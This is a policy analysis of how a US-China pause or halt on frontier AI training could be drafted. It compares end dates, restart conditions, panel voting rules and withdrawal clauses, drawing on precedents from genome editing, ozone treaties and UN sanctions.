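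| Year | Stage of Plan A | American president | Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | The United States and China agree on the deal | Winner of the 2028 election | 121st |
| 2030 | They begin limiting AI to about the level of the best human experts | Winner of the 2028 election | 121st |
| 2035 | The full pause begins | Winner of the 2032 election | 124th |
| 2040 | Development resumes | Winner of the 2036 election | 126th |

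Americans would vote in five federal elections between the year of the deal and the restart. The president who signed the deal could win a second term but not a third, so someone else would be president in 2040. China has no comparable timetable for replacing its leader, but Xi Jinping would turn 87 that year, and a successor might well be in charge.

Even the starting date of a pause or halt depends on an election. Rodriguez and Cox report that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, expects a president to face the crucial decision in 2028 or 2029. That president would be Trump in 2028 and his successor for almost all of 2029.

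The plan's writers put the chance that the deal would collapse or be seriously weakened within ten years at about 48 per cent, according to Friedman in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. That equals a steady risk of 6.3 per cent a year, which would give the deal a 49 per cent chance of lasting from 2029 to 2040. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the plan, calls collapse the biggest risk of going too slowly in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), and concludes that governments should get what they want from the deal within a decade or two.

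This is also the group's main argument against stopping completely at the start. It thinks even a well-run Plan S "would plausibly collapse within a decade or so" into another race, as quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040*. But Plan A also lets the pause continue indefinitely if researchers have not solved alignment by 2040, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, so governments that never signed the deal might have to keep it going into the 2040s.

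Plan A would bind later governments by physical as well as legal means. China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, so that each could quickly seize the other's. If the deal broke down, each government would destroy its chips rather than surrender them. A new president who left the deal would therefore lose much of the country's computing power, whether or not the treaty had an end date. Friedman doubts that a president could set up anything like this, because private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls the money, and courts would hear the companies' objections.

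### The politics in early 2027

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, according to Miller (2026) in *Balance of power latest*. That means divided government for Trump's last two years, as Viviani (2026) noted in *Democrats win House and Senate*. Trump could veto any pause Congress passes before he leaves office in January 2029.

Conditions for a statutory pause are poor under Trump, who has mostly described AI as a race. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that at the UN in September 2026 he rejected what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that whoever wins superintelligence wins. His administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 described a race for "global dominance", and Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) found progress on most of the plan's 103 recommendations within a year.

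Sanders and Casar, the main sponsors of a ban on superintelligence, will be in a stronger position in the new Congress. Sanders is an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Casar chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. But not everyone who worries about AI shares their position. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised them for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, called for an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards. Casar said some people, including some in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory American pause unless other countries agree to one.

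In September China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, accused American companies of fearmongering and said that China had no plans to slow down, White reported. But Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned that AI could threaten the Communist Party, partly through cyberattacks. Chinese leaders may therefore want protection from AI without wanting a pause. They also have reason to ask how long an American promise would last, since the United States has withdrawn twice from the Paris climate agreement and once from the Iran nuclear deal.

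If Trump changed his mind, an executive order or an informal understanding with Xi would be quicker than a law, but the next president could abandon either at once.

### A fresh decision or an easy way out?

Supporters of end dates argue that each new government should decide for itself whether to keep a pause. A government that has voted for a pause has a reason to enforce it and defend it in public, while one that inherited it can blame its predecessors for the drawbacks. The opposition may also accept a pause more readily if it expects to be in power when the pause comes up for renewal.

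Section 702, a US surveillance power, gives this argument some support. Congress created it under George W. Bush in response to terrorism, and Obama, Trump and Biden each signed a renewal, so presidents of both parties have chosen to keep it. But the intelligence agencies lobbied hard for every renewal, and an AI pause would have no equally powerful agency behind it, at least at first.

The assault weapons ban shows how an end date can spare a new government an awkward choice. Bush, who had inherited the ban from Clinton, could let it lapse without signing anything. To end a ban with no end date, he would have had to sign the repeal of a popular law.

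How much the design matters depends on what the new government wants and whether it has the votes.

| New government | A pause that has reached its end date | A statutory halt with no end date |
|---|---|---|
| Wants it and has the votes to renew | Continues | Continues |
| Wants it but lacks the votes to renew | Lapses | Continues |
| Does not much care | Lapses | Continues, perhaps with weak enforcement |
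| Opposes it but lacks the votes to repeal | Lapses | Stays in law, perhaps without enforcement |
| Opposes it and has the votes to repeal | Lapses | Ends |

Judged only on survival, the halt does at least as well as the pause in every row. Its advantage is largest when the new government supports it or has other priorities, and smallest when a hostile president refuses to enforce it. Even then, a later president could resume enforcing the law without a new vote in Congress.

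The table leaves out the vote that creates the measure. If a five-year pause could pass and an open-ended halt could not, the halt's better chances of surviving an election would not matter. The table also counts survival as a success, though a new government might have good reasons to end a pause, such as a solved safety problem or unforeseen costs. When opponents could block a repeal, an end date helps a government with such reasons, but it helps a government that wants to race just as much.

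## Can an end date and conditions be combined?

A law or treaty can contain both an end date and conditions for resuming AI development. People then have to examine the evidence by a set day, and they know in advance what to look for. But if they cannot agree by that day on whether the conditions have been met, the halt has to either lapse or continue, so drafters still have to choose a default.

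### Five ways to write the clause

Drafters can combine an end date with conditions in at least five ways. The sample wording in the table assumes a ban on large training runs and a panel of outside experts.

| Combination | How the clause might read | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum term, then conditions | The ban lasts at least five years. After that, it ends when the panel certifies that researchers have solved ten listed safety problems. | The ban continues |
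| Dated pause that an agency may extend | The ban ends after five years unless the panel extends it. | The ban ends |
| End date unless there is a finding of danger | The ban ends after five years unless the panel finds that larger training runs would be dangerous. | The ban ends |
| Halt until there is a finding of safety | The panel reports after five years and every year after that. The ban continues until it finds that larger training runs would be safe. | The ban continues |
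| Forced vote with no lapse | The governments vote after five years on whether to end the ban. It continues unless they vote to end it. | The ban continues |

Under a minimum term, early success does not shorten the ban. If researchers solved all ten problems in the second year, companies would still have to wait three more years, giving other researchers time to check the solutions for mistakes. The 1992 American law on nuclear testing also changed its default on a set date.

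An agency allowed to extend a pause, as under Amodei's waiting period, can do so for any reason the law does not rule out. It might extend the pause because of job losses or because it has not finished its report. If the law instead requires the agency to find danger first, the agency has to give a reason that a court or another government can examine.

Requiring a finding of danger to extend the ban differs from requiring a finding of safety to end it only when the panel cannot agree. Suppose the law calls a training run dangerous if it has more than a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and safe otherwise. If the panel settled on 3 per cent, the ban would continue under either clause, and if it settled on 0.5 per cent, the ban would end under either. But the panel would probably often fail to agree, given how widely experts disagree about AI.

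A forced vote makes governments take a public position without the risk that the ban will lapse by accident. The 1995 conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty worked roughly this way.

The UN Security Council has also tied the end of sanctions to an official's report that something has happened. *Ending Security Council Resolutions* (Galbraith, 2015) describes two examples. In 1995 the Council decided that some sanctions would end a fixed time after the Secretary-General reported that Bosnia, Croatia and Serbia had all signed the Dayton peace accords, which was easy to check. In 1999 it imposed sanctions on the Taliban that would end once they handed over Osama bin Laden for trial. Nobody could meet that condition after bin Laden died in 2011, although the Council had already changed the sanctions by then. An AI law could have the same problem if it required a particular company to pass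 a test before a halt ended and the company closed.

### Genome editing: five years, then national decisions

After the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018, scientists proposed a pause with a minimum term followed by conditions. In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists, including the geneticist Eric Lander and some of the inventors of the gene-editing tool CRISPR, called for a moratorium on heritable genome editing, which means changing the DNA of sperm, eggs or embryos to produce children who can pass the changes on. Reints (2019) reported in *Scientists Call for an International Moratorium on Heritable Genome Editing* that the group did not want a permanent ban.

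Governments would have pledged not to allow any such births for a fixed period, for which the group thought "five years might be appropriate", according to *New call to ban gene edited babies divides biologists* (2019). Each country could then have decided for itself whether to permit a particular use, but it would first have had to:

- give public notice that it was considering the use
- consult other countries and allow about two years for debate
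- show in an open evaluation that the use was justified
- establish that there was broad agreement in its own society.

If nobody acted when the five years ended, heritable editing would have remained off limits, because no country would have completed these steps. A country that gave notice the day after the five years ended could have approved a use about seven years after the moratorium began.

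The pledge would have been voluntary. The group opposed a binding international ban as "too rigid", according to Biopolitical Times' *One Week Later*, which collected reactions to the proposal. Stop Designer Babies, a British campaign group that wanted a permanent ban, saw the moratorium as a way to manipulate the public into eventually accepting the technology. Hille Haker of Loyola University objected that a moratorium should not state what its outcome will be. People who want a permanent limit on AI could raise the same objection to any halt with restart conditions, since the conditions imply that development will resume.

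A World Health Organization panel initially proposed a registry of gene-editing experiments and did not take up the call for a moratorium. In May 2025, three organisations representing the cell and gene therapy field called for a longer moratorium of ten years. Bruce Levine, a gene therapy researcher who spoke for one of them, said scientists lacked the tools to make heritable editing safe "now and for at least the next 10 years", according to the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025). The International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy (ISCT, 2025) added that heritable editing had few uses, other therapies were advancing quickly, and the world had not reached an ethical consensus.

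The organisations' announcement did not say how to decide what should happen after the ten years. This matters less than it would for AI, because the United States and most of Europe already ban heritable editing, and those laws would still apply when the ten years ended. The organisations also wanted countries to strengthen the bans. The call has no legal force, as BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* notes. The three organisations repeated it in November 2025, after news reports about companies trying to make heritable editing acceptable, according to ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025).

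Letting each country decide for itself suits genome editing better than AI. If one country allowed gene-edited babies, its neighbours could keep their bans, and their citizens would be in little more danger than before. But if one country resumed frontier training, every other country would be exposed to whatever it built, and its rivals would probably resume too.

### Finke's two-stage treaty

Finke recommends that the parties to an AI treaty decide together, and gives the example of a five-year cap on training compute agreed by China and the members of NATO. During those five years, the parties would set up a new organisation to propose conditions for raising the cap and to judge whether they had been met. The conditions would have to address AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse, and catastrophic effects on society.

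If the parties accepted the conditions, the cap would rise once AI developers and governments had met them. If the parties had not agreed on any conditions after five years, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. A country could withdraw at any time on four months' notice because of extraordinary events.

Finke took the idea of a new body from efforts to protect the ozone layer. In 1985 governments did not know enough to agree on limits for the chemicals that were damaging it, so they signed a convention that committed them mainly to research. Binding limits followed two years later in the Montreal Protocol. AI is advancing too fast for governments to wait that long, so Finke would impose limits at once and postpone only the conditions for relaxing them. The new body could then see how safety research progressed under the limits before it wrote the conditions.

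The parties would have to approve the conditions because some governments worry about AI much more than others. Finke fears that an organisation acting alone could set conditions too lax or too strict.

Finke bases the notice period on how fast a rival could build a data centre. If a country outside the treaty buys enough chips to train a model at the treaty's limit and starts building a facility to house them, the parties need to be free to respond before it catches up. The fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale data centre allows 12 months, and the fastest construction of any frontier facility so far took about four months. Most take longer, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* found that the sites it tracked needed between one and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt.

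With a 12-month notice period, as in Scher and colleagues' draft, a party might have to obey the limit for eight months after a rival had finished a four-month building project. Even a four-month notice period would be short enough only if the party detected the construction immediately. If detection took two months, the rival would have a two-month head start.

Four months' notice is fairly short for a treaty. It falls at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in 86 agreements that Koremenos and Allison Nau studied. The most common periods are 12 and six months, according to Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements*. The same research found that notice periods tend to be longer in treaties that members have a strong incentive to break, and an AI halt would be one. A short notice period helps a party respond to an outsider, but it gives the remaining parties little time to respond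 when a member leaves.

### What if one party refuses everything?

A weakness of Finke's plan is that a party that wants the halt to end can refuse every set of conditions and then refuse the extension. It would not have to break the treaty, give notice or point to any extraordinary event. Finke expects governments to comply mainly because violations would damage their reputations, but a government that lawfully turned down a draft would suffer less damage.

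The threat of refusal could also weaken the conditions. If governments knew that the treaty would end unless they reached an agreement, the one most eager to resume could insist on conditions that its companies had nearly met already. The others would have to accept a weak test or let the treaty end without one.

They might have warning of the refusal, because construction of a large data centre is hard to hide. A company that wanted one ready for the day after the deadline could start as late as the end of the fourth year if construction took 12 months, but would have to start about 17 months into the halt if it took 3.6 years. The construction would be ambiguous evidence, though, because the company could say it needed the building to serve customers with existing models.

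Finke suggests resolving deadlock by letting a chosen subset of the parties approve the conditions. A small country could then no longer block an agreement among 33 countries, but the United States or China still could, since each would probably insist on being in the subset.

Drafters could also reverse the default, so that the halt continued if the parties failed to agree on conditions. A government that wanted to resume would then gain nothing by refusing to agree, but a government that wanted the halt to last could keep it in place by refusing, so either default rewards one side for causing a deadlock.

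A third possibility is to let the new organisation's draft take effect unless both the United States and China reject it. Neither country could then block the draft alone. But both would fight harder over who ran the organisation, and conditions that one of them considered badly wrong could take effect, which is the risk Finke wanted to avoid.

The Iran nuclear deal shows that governments will sometimes agree to limit their own vetoes. Galbraith calls its mechanism for restoring sanctions a trigger and says the drafters of any trigger have to decide who can pull it, on what grounds, and how long it takes to work. In Iran's case, any of seven countries could pull it alone. Such a clause can persuade hesitant governments to sign, because they can undo the arrangement later. It also gives whoever holds the trigger bargaining power for as long as the deal lasts. Galbraith thinks the Security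 Council should use triggers more often but usually make them harder to pull.

An undated halt is also vulnerable if one of its parts needs regular renewal. UN sanctions on North Korea have no end date, and Russia and China have tried since 2019 to get the Security Council to ease them. But the experts who monitored the sanctions needed a new mandate every year. Russia vetoed the renewal in March 2024, weeks after the experts said they were investigating reports of arms transfers between Russia and North Korea (RTHK, *Russian veto ends monitoring of UN's N Korea sanctions*, 2024). Their mandate expired at the end of April, after 14 years of monitoring (CSIS, *Russia's Veto*). The sanctions stayed in force, but the experts no longer monitored them. A permanent ban on large training runs could lose its inspectors in the same way.

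### One deadline under all five clauses

Suppose the United States and China halt large training runs in 2027 and must decide what to do in 2032. By then researchers have solved five of the ten listed safety problems. The United States wants to resume, and China does not. (Swapping the two countries would not change the results.)

The panel has three American experts, three Chinese experts and one from elsewhere. The Americans think larger training runs are safe enough, and the Chinese think they are dangerous. The seventh expert sees that half the work is unfinished and sides with the Chinese. Under some clauses, the result depends on how many votes the panel needs to act.

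| Clause | If the panel needs five votes | If it needs four votes |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum term, then conditions | The halt continues | The halt continues |
| Dated pause that the panel may extend | The halt ends | The halt continues |
| End date unless there is a finding of danger | The halt ends | The halt continues |
| Halt until there is a finding of safety | The halt continues | The halt continues |
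| Forced vote with no lapse | The halt continues | The halt continues |
| Finke's recommendation | The halt ends | The halt ends |

If the panel needs five votes, the halt ends under two of the clauses even though most panel members think resuming is dangerous. The voting rule doesn't affect the forced vote, in which the two governments' votes cancel out, or Finke's plan, under which the United States refuses both the conditions and the extension.

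By 2034 researchers have solved all ten problems and convinced the seventh expert, but the Chinese government and its experts still want the halt to continue. If four votes are enough, the halt now ends under the minimum-term clause and the safety clause. If the panel needs five, it is one vote short and the halt continues. Under the forced vote, the halt lasts until China changes its mind, however good the evidence becomes.

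In any case where the halt continues in 2032, the United States could still leave if the treaty had a withdrawal clause. After giving four months' notice, it could resume training later that year or early in 2033, and so could China. But the American government would have to announce that it was leaving with half the safety work unfinished and explain which extraordinary events had forced it to. Some governments would hesitate to do that, though not one determined to race.

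### What each combination costs

Governments are more willing to join a treaty, and to accept strict limits, if they can easily leave it. But Helfer points out that easy exits also make them less willing to invest in complying, because they fear that others will leave. The five clauses balance these two effects differently.

| Combination | Bargaining | Clarity | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum term, then conditions | Slow, because governments must agree on a term and a list of conditions before signing | High until the term ends, then only as good as the conditions | Each side may fear that the other's experts will judge the conditions unfairly |
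| Dated pause that an agency may extend | Quick to draft, but governments will fight over appointments | Everyone knows the earliest end date but not the latest | Companies may expect endless extensions |
| End date unless there is a finding of danger | Easier for governments that want to resume | The date is clear, but people will dispute what counts as danger | Cautious governments may fear that a split panel will let the halt lapse |
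| Halt until there is a finding of safety | Hardest for governments that want to resume | There is no known end, and people will dispute what counts as safe | Governments that want to resume may fear a permanent halt |
| Forced vote with no lapse | Quick to draft, because nobody has to define safety | High, since everyone knows the date and the default | A government that keeps losing the vote may feel trapped |

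Drafters can reduce some of these drawbacks. Limiting the total length of extensions would reassure companies that an agency could not prolong a pause forever, but the pause might then end before the work was done. Finke's plan makes the treaty easier to sign by postponing the hardest negotiation, which is over the conditions. The parties would then have to finish that negotiation as the end date approached, when a government that wanted to resume would have the most leverage.

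Helfer warns that if a treaty becomes more burdensome than its members expected and they have no acceptable way out, many may break it. A government that saw no lawful way out might resume AI training in secret, without the warning that formal notice would at least give its rivals.
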